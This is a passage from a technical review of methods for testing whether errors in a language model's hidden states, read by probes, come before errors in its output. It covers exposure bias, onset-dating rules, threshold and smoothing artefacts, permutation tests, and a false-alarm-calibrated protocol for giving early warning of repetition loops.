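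Rathmayr and colleagues gave a language model source passages, a question and a finished answer, without having it generate any text. A linear probe on the model's averaged hidden states then predicted whether the passages supported the answer. On answers from six other models, probes on four models used this way reached an AUROC of 0.879 to 0.894. In a smaller comparison, the averaged states gave 0.73 to 0.80, while the hidden state just before the answer gave 0.52, barely better than guessing. The probe's information therefore came almost entirely from the answer itself. This fits the earlier finding in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (2024) that a model's hidden states differ depending on whether a researcher attaches a correct or a false answer to the same question.

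None of this rules out an early warning in the model that writes the text. Two models often lack the same knowledge, so just before an invented name, a model reading the text may be in much the same state as the model that wrote it. But Obeso and colleagues score an entity by the highest probe reading on any of its tokens, so their accuracy figures mix warnings with reactions to tokens already written. A test of whether the warning comes first has to use only positions before the entity's first token.

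### The dispute over exposure bias

Researchers have long argued over whether a model's own errors cause more errors. Language models see only reference text in training. The theory of exposure bias holds that this leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes, so one mistake creates an unfamiliar context, which leads to more mistakes.

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, replied that this training method follows directly from maximum likelihood. By the chain rule, the probability of a text is

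$$p(w_{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid w_{1:t-1}),$$

and the earlier words in each factor are the true ones. A model that matched the distribution of human text exactly would also write exactly as humans do. In Schmidt's view, exposure bias is therefore just a failure to generalize, judged by some standard other than likelihood.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, found that a language model's continuations scored about the same after its own text as after real text. They had a small transformer, trained on Wikipedia, continue both kinds of text, and divided its score after real text by its score after its own text. A ratio above 1 would indicate harm from the model's own text. For openings of 20 to 60 words, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.008 on five measures of quality and diversity, with little or no growth as the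 openings got longer. Shuffling the words of a real opening raised the ratio only to between 1.06 and 1.10, so the model recovered well even from badly damaged text.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion. They treated a language model as a learner that imitates an expert. If the average error per step on reference text is $\epsilon$, the total excess error $R$ over $T$ free-running steps satisfies

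$$T\epsilon \le R \le T^2\epsilon.$$

The lower bound applies when errors do not affect later steps, and the upper bound is the worst case, in which errors keep making later steps worse. Arora and colleagues compared the small model GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the expert. Total error grew almost quadratically over texts of up to 512 tokens. It exceeded the lower bound by 61% with greedy decoding and by 39% with ordinary sampling. Perplexity, the usual test score, did not reflect this growth because it measures error only on reference text.

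The two results conflict less than they seem to, because He et al. scored the overall quality of short sampled continuations, while Arora et al. compared predictions at every token of much longer texts. Arora et al. also found more accumulated error under greedy decoding, which produced very repetitive text. Their expert was a GPT-2 model, so its predictions may be a poor standard on strange text.

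The dispute continues. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) trained a small model to copy a larger one and found that their predictions differed more on the small model's own text than on reference text, and that this gap grew as the text got longer. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, treat exposure bias as established and argue that resetting each input to the correct text prevents an error from affecting later states.

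### Errors placed in the history

Sinha and colleagues avoided some of the difficulty by controlling how many errors are in a model's context. They gave each model a dictionary of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the user names a word and the model adds its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

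To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, any decline from the first turn has to come from the length of the conversation. Accuracy did decline somewhat in the smaller models, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call the effect of the errors self-conditioning. They judge each step against the previous answer, so a wrong total carried forward cannot by itself explain the fall. They suggest that the models continue the pattern in the history, including the tendency to make errors.

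Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not the effect of errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but all three got worse as the researchers added errors to it. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, while asking it to check its earlier answers gave mixed results.

Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to solve the task instead of continuing the text, or that the models may work out each turn afresh because the history does not include their earlier reasoning.

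Reasoning does not always give this protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models failed solutions to the problem they were about to solve, and told them to check each one first. On hard problems from one mathematics competition, a single failed solution cut the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-20B from 52% to 18%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%, but on the following year's competition it fell from 88% to 82%. Telling models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. The failed solutions came from a small group of open models, so for most of the models tested, the experiment measures the effect of other models' errors in the context, not of their own earlier errors.

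A model's performance without errors in its context may also poorly predict its performance with them. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured the rank correlation between the two across problems. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 0.30 after two wrong answers and about zero after ten. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 0.73 after two. At least for small models, confidence on a teacher-forced text is therefore weak evidence of how they behave after a mistake.

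### Separating the effects

The simplest protection is to cut each free-running text at its first output error and measure the lead only up to that point. Until then, no wrong token has entered the context, so none can affect the probe's reading or the output. Texts without an error stay in the analysis in full.

To study what happens after the first error, researchers can compare texts that are identical except for one token. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) did this with 22 open models and pairs of yes/no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as "Yes" or "No" and measured the change in its second. Because the two conversations differ only in that first answer, it causes every difference in the model's later states and answers. Subtracting the hidden state at "No" from the one at "Yes"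 gave a direction for each question. The more similar two questions' directions were, the more strongly answering one shifted the other toward the same answer, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85 across models. One written token can therefore change the hidden states in a way that predicts later output.

The same method can separate a wrong record from a wrong word in the box story. Researchers collect some stories in which the probe reads box C correctly at token 75 and some in which it does not, and then control the next token:

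| Record of box C at token 75 | Token 76 | Possible sources of later errors |
|---|---|---|
| right | "ring" | length and difficulty |
| right | "key" (injected) | the written word, as well as length and difficulty |
| wrong | "ring" (repaired) | whatever the correct word failed to fix |
| wrong | "key" (the model's own) | the record and the written word together |

After token 76, every version continues with the same supplied text, and the researcher asks about box C on a side branch at each position. Only versions of the same story have matching prefixes. Comparing different stories with right and wrong records is less reliable, because the stories with wrong records are probably harder. The repaired version has another problem, because "ring" reveals the answer, as the correct responses do in Zhang's tests. A version in which the inventory skips box C avoids this by leaving the record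 unchanged.

Injected words can also be ones that the model would almost never write, so its response to them may be unusual. Errors that the model makes on its own are better to study. Researchers can collect them by sampling many continuations of the same prefix and keeping those that contain errors.

The measure itself may also drift as a text gets longer. *Adversarial Post-Training of Foundation Models for High-Frequency Trading* (2026) checked for this in a model that generates financial market messages. The model continued 4,096 real contexts, and its continuations diverged from the real ones 3.1 times as much in the last 25 messages as in the first 25. The same measure stayed flat when applied to two sets of real data, so length alone did not cause the growth. The equivalent control in the box story would compare two correct continuations.

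Comparing lags across the versions can show when an internal error only seems to come first. Suppose the record is right at token 75 and the researcher injects "key". The probe reads "key" from token 76, and the model writes "key" again when the story returns to box C at token 120. On its own, this later error has an internal lead of 44 tokens, but the injected word came before both. In free-running text, any error after the first can have a lead of this kind. If the record is wrong at token 75 and the inventory skips box C, a later "key" can't be explained by an earlier written word, so a lead that remains in this version is better evidence that the internal error came first.

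## Aligning the two onsets and reading the lag

The measured lead depends heavily on the rules for dating the two onsets, and some common rules produce a lead even when errors begin in both series at the same time.

### Onset rules and leads

Let $u_t$ be the internal-error score at position $t$, such as the probe's margin with its sign reversed, and $w_t$ the output-error score, such as the same quantity computed from side-branch answers. For both, higher means worse. An onset rule consists of a threshold $c$ and a number $k$ of consecutive positions. The onset is the start of the first run of $k$ positions that all reach the threshold, and the lead $L$ is the difference between the two onsets:

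$$\tau_I = \min\{t : u_t, \dots, u_{t+k-1} \ge c_I\}, \qquad \tau_O = \min\{t : w_t, \dots, w_{t+k-1} \ge c_O\}, \qquad L = \tau_O - \tau_I.$$

Suppose the threshold is 0, $k$ is 3, and the probe's scores from token 39 to token 44 are −2, 1, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The isolated crossing at token 40 does not count, so the internal onset is at token 42. The run is not confirmed until token 44, so a live warning would come two tokens after the recorded onset. Both onsets need to be dated the same way, because using the start of the run for one and the end for the other would shift the lead by two tokens.

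Each sequence with two onsets gives one lead, and the spread of the leads matters as much as their average. If nearly all the leads fall between 18 and 22 tokens, the two errors are probably connected, unless the layout of the texts fixes both positions. If the leads are scattered from 0 to 100 tokens around the same average, the errors may be unrelated.

If the analysis stops at the first output error, it cannot record an internal onset that comes after the output onset. Every recorded lead is then zero or more, so an average above zero is no evidence that internal errors come first. When the text is supplied and the questions are asked on side branches, both the internal and output series continue after an error in either one, so the lead can also be negative.

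### Sequences with one onset or none

Many sequences have no lead at all because one or both onsets are missing. Here is an invented set of 200 stories:

| Onsets in the story | Stories |
|---|---|
| both, internal first | 40 |
| both, output first or at the same token | 10 |
| internal only | 60 |
| output only | 30 |
| neither | 60 |

The internal error came first in 80% of the 50 stories with both onsets. But an internal error came before the output error in only half of the 80 stories that contain an output error. Another 60 stories had an internal error but no output error before the text ended. The full table should therefore accompany any average lead.

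Dropping incomplete sequences also makes the leads look shorter. Imagine ten stories in which the internal onset is at token 50 and the output error would follow 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 tokens later. If every story ends at token 100, only the five shortest leads are visible. They average 30 tokens, while the true average is 55. Giving the other five a lead of 50 raises the average only to 40. We can tell from the data that half of the leads are 50 tokens or less and the rest are longer. The longer leads are censored, and hazard models can use them without guessing their length.

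### Averages aligned to the output onset

Another way to read the lag is to shift every sequence so that its output onset falls at position 0, then average the internal scores at each position from, say, −20 to +20. If the average rises before 0, internal errors tend to come first.

This average can rise gradually even when the internal score jumps abruptly in every sequence. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 in ten sequences, with leads of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 tokens, the average climbs steadily from 0.1 at position −10 to 1 at position −1. The climb starts at the longest lead, 10 tokens, so reading the lag from its start would overstate the average lead, which is 5.5 tokens.

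The average should include the same sequences at every position. A sequence whose output goes wrong at token 12 has no position −20, so without this restriction the left end of the plot would include only sequences with late errors. Aligning the output scores to the internal onset also helps, because that average includes internal errors that never reached the output.

### One curve, two thresholds

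Suppose both scores follow exactly the same curve,

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-50)/5}},$$

which rises from near 0 to near 1 around token 50. It reaches a threshold $c$ at $t = 50 + 5\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. With a threshold of 0.3 for the internal score and 0.7 for the output score, the onsets are at 45.8 and 54.2, and the internal error appears to lead by about 8.5 tokens. If the curve rose four times as slowly, the same thresholds would give a lead of 34 tokens.

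Using one threshold for both series does not solve the problem, because the scores may be on different scales. For example, if the output score is the square of the internal score, the two rise together, but the internal score reaches 0.5 at token 50 and the output score at about token 54.4.

A threshold sweep repeats the analysis over many pairs of thresholds. In the first example, swapping the thresholds turns the lead of 8.5 tokens into a lag of 8.5 tokens, which shows that the lead was an artefact of the thresholds. A real lead should appear across a wide range of reasonable pairs, including pairs that give both series the same false-alarm rate.

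### Noise can move an onset either way

A noisy series sometimes crosses its threshold by chance. If the chance is 2% at each token and the crossings are independent, the probability of at least one within 50 tokens is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

Suppose both series truly go wrong at token 51, so neither has a real lead, but only the probe's series has chance crossings. The probe then appears to go first in 64% of sequences, and the average lead is about 19 tokens.

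A false-crossing rate of 2% is high compared with the rate of real errors in some texts. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) examined RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which annotators marked passages that the source documents do not support. It found that an unsupported passage begins at only about 0.6% of the tokens that follow a supported token. A 2% false-crossing rate would therefore produce more than three false onsets for every real one.

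Crossings at neighboring tokens are rarely independent, because neighboring hidden states resemble each other. Requiring three crossings in a row can therefore leave many false onsets, though it would remove almost all of them if the crossings were independent. For example, if a false crossing continues to the next token 80% of the time, 64% of false crossings last at least three tokens and pass the rule.

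Noise can also make an onset look late, because a strict threshold misses the weak beginning of a change. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, measured this in simulated brain recordings with a true onset at 160 milliseconds. He tested six methods of estimating the onset, each on 10,000 simulated datasets. The typical estimate was 22 to 44 milliseconds late, depending on the method, but between 0.3% and 32% of estimates were too early. The method with the smallest average error, which looks for the point where the mean and variance change, was typically 24 milliseconds late, while the strictest threshold was typically 44 milliseconds late. If we used the first method on one series and the strictest threshold on an identical one, the first series would falsely appear to lead by about 20 milliseconds, or 10 samples.

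Error-free sequences show how often a warning would appear by chance. For each output onset, the researcher takes the same position in sequences without an error, preferably before the same kind of word, and checks whether the probe crossed its threshold in the previous 20 tokens. If the false-crossing rate is 2% per token, the probe will have crossed before 33% of these control positions. If 40% of real output errors have such a warning, that is only 7 percentage points above chance.

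### Smoothing brings later errors forward

Researchers often smooth a noisy series by averaging each position with its neighbors on both sides, which lets later scores affect earlier ones. For example, suppose a score jumps from 0 to 1 at token 50, and the onset is the first token where a centered 21-token average exceeds 0.3. The average at token 46 includes seven tokens that score 1, so it is 0.33 and the onset moves four tokens earlier. If both series jump at token 50 but the researcher smooths only the probe's, the probe appears to lead by four tokens. The onset moves earlier whenever the threshold is less than half the height of the jump.

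Widmann and Schröger (2012), in *Filter Effects and Filter Artifacts in the Analysis of Electrophysiological Data*, found a shift of similar size in simulated brain recordings. Smoothing with well-chosen filters moved the detected onset 4 to 12 milliseconds (two to six samples) earlier. A previous simulation had found shifts of tens or even hundreds of milliseconds, which they attribute mainly to a badly designed filter and unrealistically clean data.

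The effect can also create a false finding in real data. In *Detection of Near-Threshold Sounds is Independent of EEG Phase*, listeners' chances of hearing a faint sound seemed to vary between 40% and 60% with the phase of a slow brain wave when the sound began. This pattern appeared when the researchers used filters that combined data from before and after each moment, which mixed the brain's response to the sound into the reading at its start.

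Detectors that read a whole text before scoring it have the same problem. Itkin trained small networks to mark unsupported passages and averaged their scores around the start of 1,305 such passages. Just before the start, a network that read from left to right averaged 0.42, while one that read from right to left averaged 0.49 because it had already seen the passage. The Othello step-length detector's score rose up to three moves early for the same reason.

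A filter that uses only the current and earlier positions avoids this problem. Widmann and Schröger recommend such filters for dating onsets, but the filters add a delay. In the example above, averaging each token with the 20 before it puts the onset at token 56, six tokens late. Applying the same filter to both series does not always cancel the delay, because a large jump crosses the threshold sooner than a small one after filtering. If both series jump at token 50, the first to five times the threshold and the second to twice the threshold, the filtered onsets are at tokens 54 and 60. The series with the larger jump then seems to lead by six tokens.

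### Swapping onsets between sequences

Two series that drift slowly can appear related when they are not. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a satirical 2021 demonstration in which Guido Meijer found that 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Internal and output errors may both become more common as a text gets longer, so they can correlate for the same reason.

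Neuroscientists test for this by pairing the neural activity from one session with the behavior from another. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* compares the total correlation over the real pairs with the totals from 1,000 random re-pairings. Re-pairing leaves each series intact, including its drift, and breaks only the link between the two. The same test can be applied to a language model by pairing the probe's series from one text with the output onset from another.

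Re-pairing internal and output onsets across texts can't test the average lead, because that depends only on the average position of each onset. Suppose the internal and output onsets are at tokens 40 and 60 in one text, and 90 and 110 in another. Both leads are 20. If we swap the output onsets, the leads become 70 and −30, but the average is still 20. We can instead test the share of output onsets with an internal onset in the 30 tokens before them, which falls from 100% to zero in this example. The average internal signal aligned to the output onset also works. If $B$ random re-pairings produce $b$ values at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(1+b)/(1+B)$.

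The texts should be about the same length, and positions should be counted from the event that both errors could follow. In the box story, this is the point where the key is replaced. Otherwise, the swap would pair onsets from stories in which the key is replaced at different points, and any two errors that occur after the replacement would look connected.

Shuffling the individual tokens of a series is easier but destroys the drift that the test needs to keep. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) deliberately includes this kind of shuffle as an example of a miscalibrated test. Researchers can instead slide one series along the other and wrap its end around to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes such shifts as permutations that preserve the dependence between neighboring positions. They suit series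 whose statistical properties stay constant throughout, but a probe's errors may change with position. When a program generates the texts, researchers can also generate new ones for comparison, much as *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* uses artificial sessions as a baseline.

### When a model settles on an answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured how long before writing an answer a model settles on it. They gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in several lines of working before a final line with the verdict. At each earlier token, they computed how strongly the model favored one verdict over the other:

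$$\delta_t = \log P_t(\text{yes}) - \log P_t(\text{no}),$$

where $P_t$ is the probability of the corresponding final line, or of equivalent wording, as a continuation at that point. This is a side-branch measure and needs no probe.

The model counts as committed from the first token at which $\delta_t$ favors the verdict it eventually gives, has a size of at least 2, and never changes sign again before the verdict. A size of 2 means that the favored verdict has 88% of the probability shared between the two. All leads are in tokens:

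| Task | Runs | Mean position of verdict | Mean lead at threshold 2 (95% interval) | Mean lead at threshold 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 96 | 43.1 | 17.4 (14.9 to 20.2) | 13.7 |
| Same, reworded prompt | 96 | 53.8 | 19.7 (16.6 to 22.8) | 15.3 |
| Same, different answer words | 96 | 41.3 | 17.2 (14.6 to 20.1) | 16.2 |
| Is one sum larger than another? | 64 | 36.6 | 31.1 (28.3 to 33.6) | 20.8 |

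The intervals come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws runs at random with replacement and recomputes the average. Zhang and colleagues drew whole runs because the tokens within a run are not independent. Researchers with several continuations of each prompt can draw prompts first and then continuations within each prompt, as Rousselet does with participants and trials.

In the threshold sweep, the leads remain at thresholds other than 2, though a stricter threshold shortens them by 1 to 10 tokens. Missing onsets also make little difference. In the last task, two of the 64 runs never met the rule, and counting their leads as zero lowers the average only from 31.1 to 30.1 tokens. In the three even-or-odd tasks, the median lead was only 9 or 10 tokens, so a minority of long leads raised the averages.

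The definition makes every lead at least 1, so the intervals would exclude zero even without early commitment. A better baseline is the lead that random sign changes would produce. In the first task, $\delta_t$ changed sign about 4.3 times per run. If those changes fell at random over 43 tokens, the stretch after the last one would average at least 8 tokens. The observed lead was longer, at 17.4 tokens.

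The leads also depend on the output format. In the even-or-odd tasks, the line before the verdict already states whether the total is even, so the last few tokens of each lead come after the text has revealed the answer. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment and controlled the output format more tightly, the average leads fell to between 3.5 and 4.7 tokens in these tasks and to 13.7 in the comparison task.

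They also tried a rule that stops at the first token where $|\delta_t| \geq 2$ and the last three available signs agree, without using the rest of the run. In the first task it stopped almost immediately, 42.9 tokens before the verdict on average, but it picked the eventual verdict only 52% of the time. Dropping the requirement that the preference never change again more than doubled the apparent lead but made the rule useless for predicting the verdict. Rules tuned on some runs of the repeated experiment picked the eventual verdict in other runs 90% to 100% of the time, with average leads of 6 to 18 tokens.

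The study provides little evidence about errors because nearly all the answers were right. In eight runs of the comparison task, the model settled on a wrong verdict, on average 18.6 tokens before writing it, compared with 32.9 tokens for right verdicts. In those runs, a side-branch error came before the written error, but both are measures of output, so they cannot show whether a hidden state went wrong before either.

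### Entropy jumps at the error itself

Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropogram-Guided Visual Realignment Decoding*, aligned a different signal to the start of an error. They had Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that takes images as well as text, reason step by step about pictures. At each token they recorded the entropy of its predictions,

$$H_t = -\sum_x p(x \mid x_{<t}) \log p(x \mid x_{<t}),$$

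which is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens.

The researchers compared 763 responses containing hallucinations, defined as claims that do not fit the picture, with 465 correct responses. They set position 0 at the first hallucinated token, or at a random token in the correct responses. At each position up to 20 tokens on either side, they averaged the change in entropy from the previous token. At position 0, entropy rose by an average of 0.245 in the hallucinated responses and 0.012 in the correct ones. The difference between the groups was much smaller before position 0, and entropy fell sharply one token after it.

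By this measure the lead is zero. The entropy at position 0 describes the distribution from which the model then samples the first wrong token, so it could still serve as a warning just before the error.

The twentyfold difference between the groups exaggerates the effect. Over a whole response, rises and falls in entropy cancel, and the average change is just

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}(H_t - H_{t-1}) = \frac{H_T - H_1}{T-1},$$

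which is close to zero for any long response. A random position is therefore almost certain to give a small average. Hallucinations probably also tend to start at names, objects or numbers, where entropy may rise in correct text too. The first words of correct claims would make a better control, as would matching positions, since a separate check of 270 responses found the errors mostly in the first fifth of the text.

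Single cases can suggest a lead that the average does not support. In one response that Deng and colleagues examine, entropy spikes several times before the model wrongly describes a tidy room as a mess. But spikes are common even in correct responses, where entropy rose by more than the study's threshold at 8.5% of tokens. If spikes occurred independently at that rate, 83% of 20-token stretches would contain at least one.

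Itkin found a similar jump in RAGTruth, where entropy rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of 1,136 unsupported passages. He measured it with TinyLlama, a small model that had not written the answers, so the jump can be detected without access to the internal state of the model that wrote them. It may partly reflect the kind of word that begins an unsupported claim. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, also found that entropy identifies the first hallucinated token better than the ones after it. Averaging entropy over a whole passage would therefore weaken a detector's strongest signal. Averaging over a window centered on each token would also make the jump appear to start before the error.

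## Setting thresholds by false-alarm rate

A threshold sweep can show that a lead depends on the thresholds, but not which pair to use. One way to choose the pair is to decide in advance how often each signal may raise a false alarm. The researcher computes each signal on validation sequences that contain no error, finds the lowest threshold that keeps its false alarms within that rate, and uses that threshold for all new sequences.

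### One rate for both signals

A lead-lag test needs this calibration for both the probe's error score and the output-error score, with the same false-alarm rate for each. Differences in scale then no longer affect the result. In the earlier example, where the output score is the square of the internal score, a threshold of 0.5 on the internal score would correspond to 0.25 on the output score at the same false-alarm rate. Both scores reach those thresholds at token 50, so the false lead disappears.

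The noisier signal needs a higher threshold to stay within the same false-alarm rate, so it crosses its threshold later even if both signals begin to rise together.

The threshold also depends on which sequences are treated as error-free. In the invented set of 200 stories, 120 had no output error, but 60 of those had an internal one. Setting the probe's threshold on the 120 stories at a 5% false-alarm rate allows crossings in only six of them, so the probe misses at least 54 of the 60 internal errors. That is reasonable for a warning system, where an alarm with no later output error is a false alarm. To test which error comes first, it may be better to calibrate the probe on simple stories where internal errors are unlikely, although the probe may be less noisy on such stories.

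### The PREWARN protocol

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, developed a protocol of this kind, called PREWARN, for failures that begin at a known token. Let $H$ be the validation responses without a failure, and $a_r$ the first position in response $r$ where the score reaches the threshold $c$, with $a_r = \infty$ if it never does. For a false-alarm budget $\beta$, the threshold is

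$$c(\beta) = \min\big\{c : |\{r \in H : a_r < \infty\}| \le \beta\,|H|\big\}.$$

With 1,000 such responses and a false-alarm limit of 5%, at most 50 may contain an alarm. Each response counts once, however many of its tokens cross the threshold.

The threshold then stays fixed on the test responses. Let $F$ be the test responses that fail, $o_r$ the onset of the failure in response $r$, and $A$ the responses in $F$ with an alarm anywhere. The detection rate is $|A|/|F|$. The early-warning rate $E$ and the median lead $L$ are

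$$E = \frac{|\{r \in A : a_r < o_r\}|}{|A|}, \qquad L = \mathrm{median}_{r \in A}\,(o_r - a_r).$$

(De Negri and colleagues subtract in the other order, so their early alarms have negative leads.)

They also measure warning coverage, the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset at which the score $s_t$ reaches the threshold:

$$\mathrm{Warn} = \frac{\sum_{r \in F}\sum_{t=\max(1,\,o_r-256)}^{o_r-1}\mathbf{1}[s_t \ge c]}{\sum_{r \in F}\min(256,\,o_r-1)}.$$

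A probe that flags tokens everywhere would score well on this measure, so the baseline is the share of tokens it flags earlier in the same responses.

The baseline for chance is a detector that flags each token at random with probability $q$. If $T_r$ is the length of response $r$, they choose $q$ so that

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{r \in H}\big(1-(1-q)^{T_r}\big) = \beta.$$

This detector stays within the same budget but knows nothing about the text.

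### Repetition loops in three models

De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to looping, where a response starts repeating a pattern and continues until it reaches the length limit. They sampled responses of up to 4,096 tokens from three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, with 10 responses to each of 3,630 prompts. They put all responses to a prompt in the same split. On the main test set, 3% of responses from Apertus, 8% from Llama and 9% from Mistral looped.

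Claude Sonnet 5 judged every response that reached the limit and quoted the place where the loop began. Human reviewers then checked all of these responses in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops, but kept Claude's exact onset in only 74% of the confirmed loops from Apertus, 92% from Llama and 87% from Mistral. On ten Apertus responses, Claude had put the onset 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so alarms inside the loop would have counted as warnings. The results below use the corrected onsets.

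The probes were linear classifiers on one layer, which the researchers trained to give a high score from 256 tokens before the onset onwards. The output signals were the average entropy and the average surprisal over the last 256 or 512 tokens, both inverted because a model in a loop becomes very confident. At a 5% budget, each cell gives the early-warning rate and the median position of the first alarm relative to the onset:

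| Signal | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 66%, 172 tokens before | 59%, 137 before | 26%, 108 after |
| Entropy | 11%, 536 after | 12%, 964 after | 8%, 496 after |
| Surprisal | 13%, 400 after | 10%, 945 after | 5%, 347 after |
| Random alarms | 25%, 985 after | 34%, 632 after | 17%, 1,254 after |

The early-warning rate overstates how well the random baseline did because it leaves out loops without an alarm, and random alarms occurred in only about a third of loops. Random alarms came before the onset in just 6% to 10% of all loops, about as often as the entropy and surprisal alarms. The probes fired in nearly every loop, so even on Mistral they gave an early alarm several times as often as the random baseline.

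The probes seem to detect different things in the three models, judging by the share of tokens they flagged. On Apertus, the probe flagged 19% of the last 256 tokens before a loop and 6% of earlier tokens. On Llama, the figures were 9% and 3%. On Mistral, they were 3% and 5%, so there was no sign of a signal that grew as the loop approached. De Negri and colleagues suggest that in Mistral such a signal may be weak or absent until the loop begins.

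They also trained probes together with adapters, as Obeso and colleagues did. This more than doubled warning coverage in every model but raised the early-warning rate by only 4 to 6 percentage points, because many of the new flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm. So most of the early warning was available in the unmodified model's hidden states.

The comparison with entropy and surprisal favors the probes. The probes were trained to fire early, while the output signals had no trained weights and were averaged over hundreds of past tokens, which delays them. The output signals also measure confidence, which rises only once the model is repeating itself. A fairer test would train a classifier on the output probabilities, with the same target and budget as the probe. Without that test, the results show that a probe can predict many loops, but not that the information reaches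 the hidden states before the output probabilities. The probes also don't read a tracked state that can be checked against a true value, so an early alarm predicts a loop but doesn't identify an internal error in the sense of the box story.

### The lead changes with the budget

The choice of budget can reverse the order of the alarm and the onset. These are the median positions of the probe's first alarm at three budgets:

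| False-alarm budget | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38 tokens after | 250 after | 300 after |
| 5% | 172 before | 137 before | 108 after |
| 10% | 253 before | 368 before | 57 after |

A claim that a probe leads by 172 tokens is therefore incomplete without the probe's false-alarm rate. Setting the threshold for earlier alarms also makes a larger share of them false. Out of 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 loop. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe gives about 13 correct early warnings and 14 false alarms, so about half of the alarms raised before any loop are correct. At 5%, it gives 21 correct warnings and 54 false alarms (28% correct), and at 10%, it gives 24 and 104 (19% correct).

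A threshold may also fail to keep its false-alarm rate on new kinds of text. On two sources excluded from training and validation, thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate produced false alarms in only 0.3% of responses. The early-warning rate fell to 46% on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Llama's 20% is close to the 18% it reached on familiar sources at a 1% false-alarm rate, so much of its fall may have happened because the threshold was in effect stricter on the new sources.

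De Negri and colleagues list several limits. They place the onset at the first token of the first loop, before any repetition is visible, and marking it later would lengthen every lead. They count a response that loops and then stops by itself as healthy, so some alarms count as false even though a loop occurred. They did not test whether the probes can tell a loop from repetition that the user requested. They chose the training method using loops alone. Part of the signal on Apertus and Llama may reflect how long the response has run.

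### Why AUROC missed the difference

Researchers usually judge such probes by AUROC over whole responses, which uses the highest score in each response and ignores where it occurs. When a loop fills thousands of tokens, a probe has many chances to reach a high score after the loop starts. Even a rule that flags only the last token of responses that reach the length limit had an AUROC of 0.999 on all three models, although it can never flag a loop before it starts.

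De Negri and colleagues demonstrated the problem by altering the scores of one Apertus probe, which had an AUROC of 0.9998, with the allowed false-alarm rate set at 1%. The original scores gave an early-warning rate of 24%. Shuffling the scores within each response raised it to 96%, and deleting all but the highest score lowered it to 1%. AUROC stayed the same throughout because each response kept its highest score.

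AUROC was also a poor guide for choosing between real probes. It stayed above 0.96 at every layer of Apertus, while warning coverage was seven times as high at the best layer as at the worst. Across 27 ways of training a probe, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by warning coverage (rank correlation 0.33).

### Per token or per sequence

PREWARN's budget limits the share of responses that contain a false alarm. Other studies limit the share of tokens that are falsely flagged, which is much looser at the same percentage. If each token independently has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$, or about $np$ when $np$ is small. At a rate of 1% per token, 70% of error-free 120-token answers would contain a false alarm. Limiting this to 1% of answers requires a rate of about one in 12,000 per token, which is lower by a factor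 roughly equal to the answer's length in tokens. PREWARN's random detector, at its 5% budget, flagged only about one token in 10,000.

In practice, alarms often come in runs, which makes the conversion less exact. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that without assuming independence, the rate per sequence can be anywhere from $p$ to $np$, capped at 1. More data on single tokens can't determine where in that range the rate falls, so researchers have to measure it on whole sequences.

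Whole sequences are scarcer than tokens. Gao calculates how many independent error-free sequences $m$ a researcher needs to be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is at most $\beta$, even with the threshold at the highest score seen:

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\beta)}.$$

This gives 59 sequences for a 5% rate and 299 for 1%. Ten responses to one prompt do not count as ten independent sequences.

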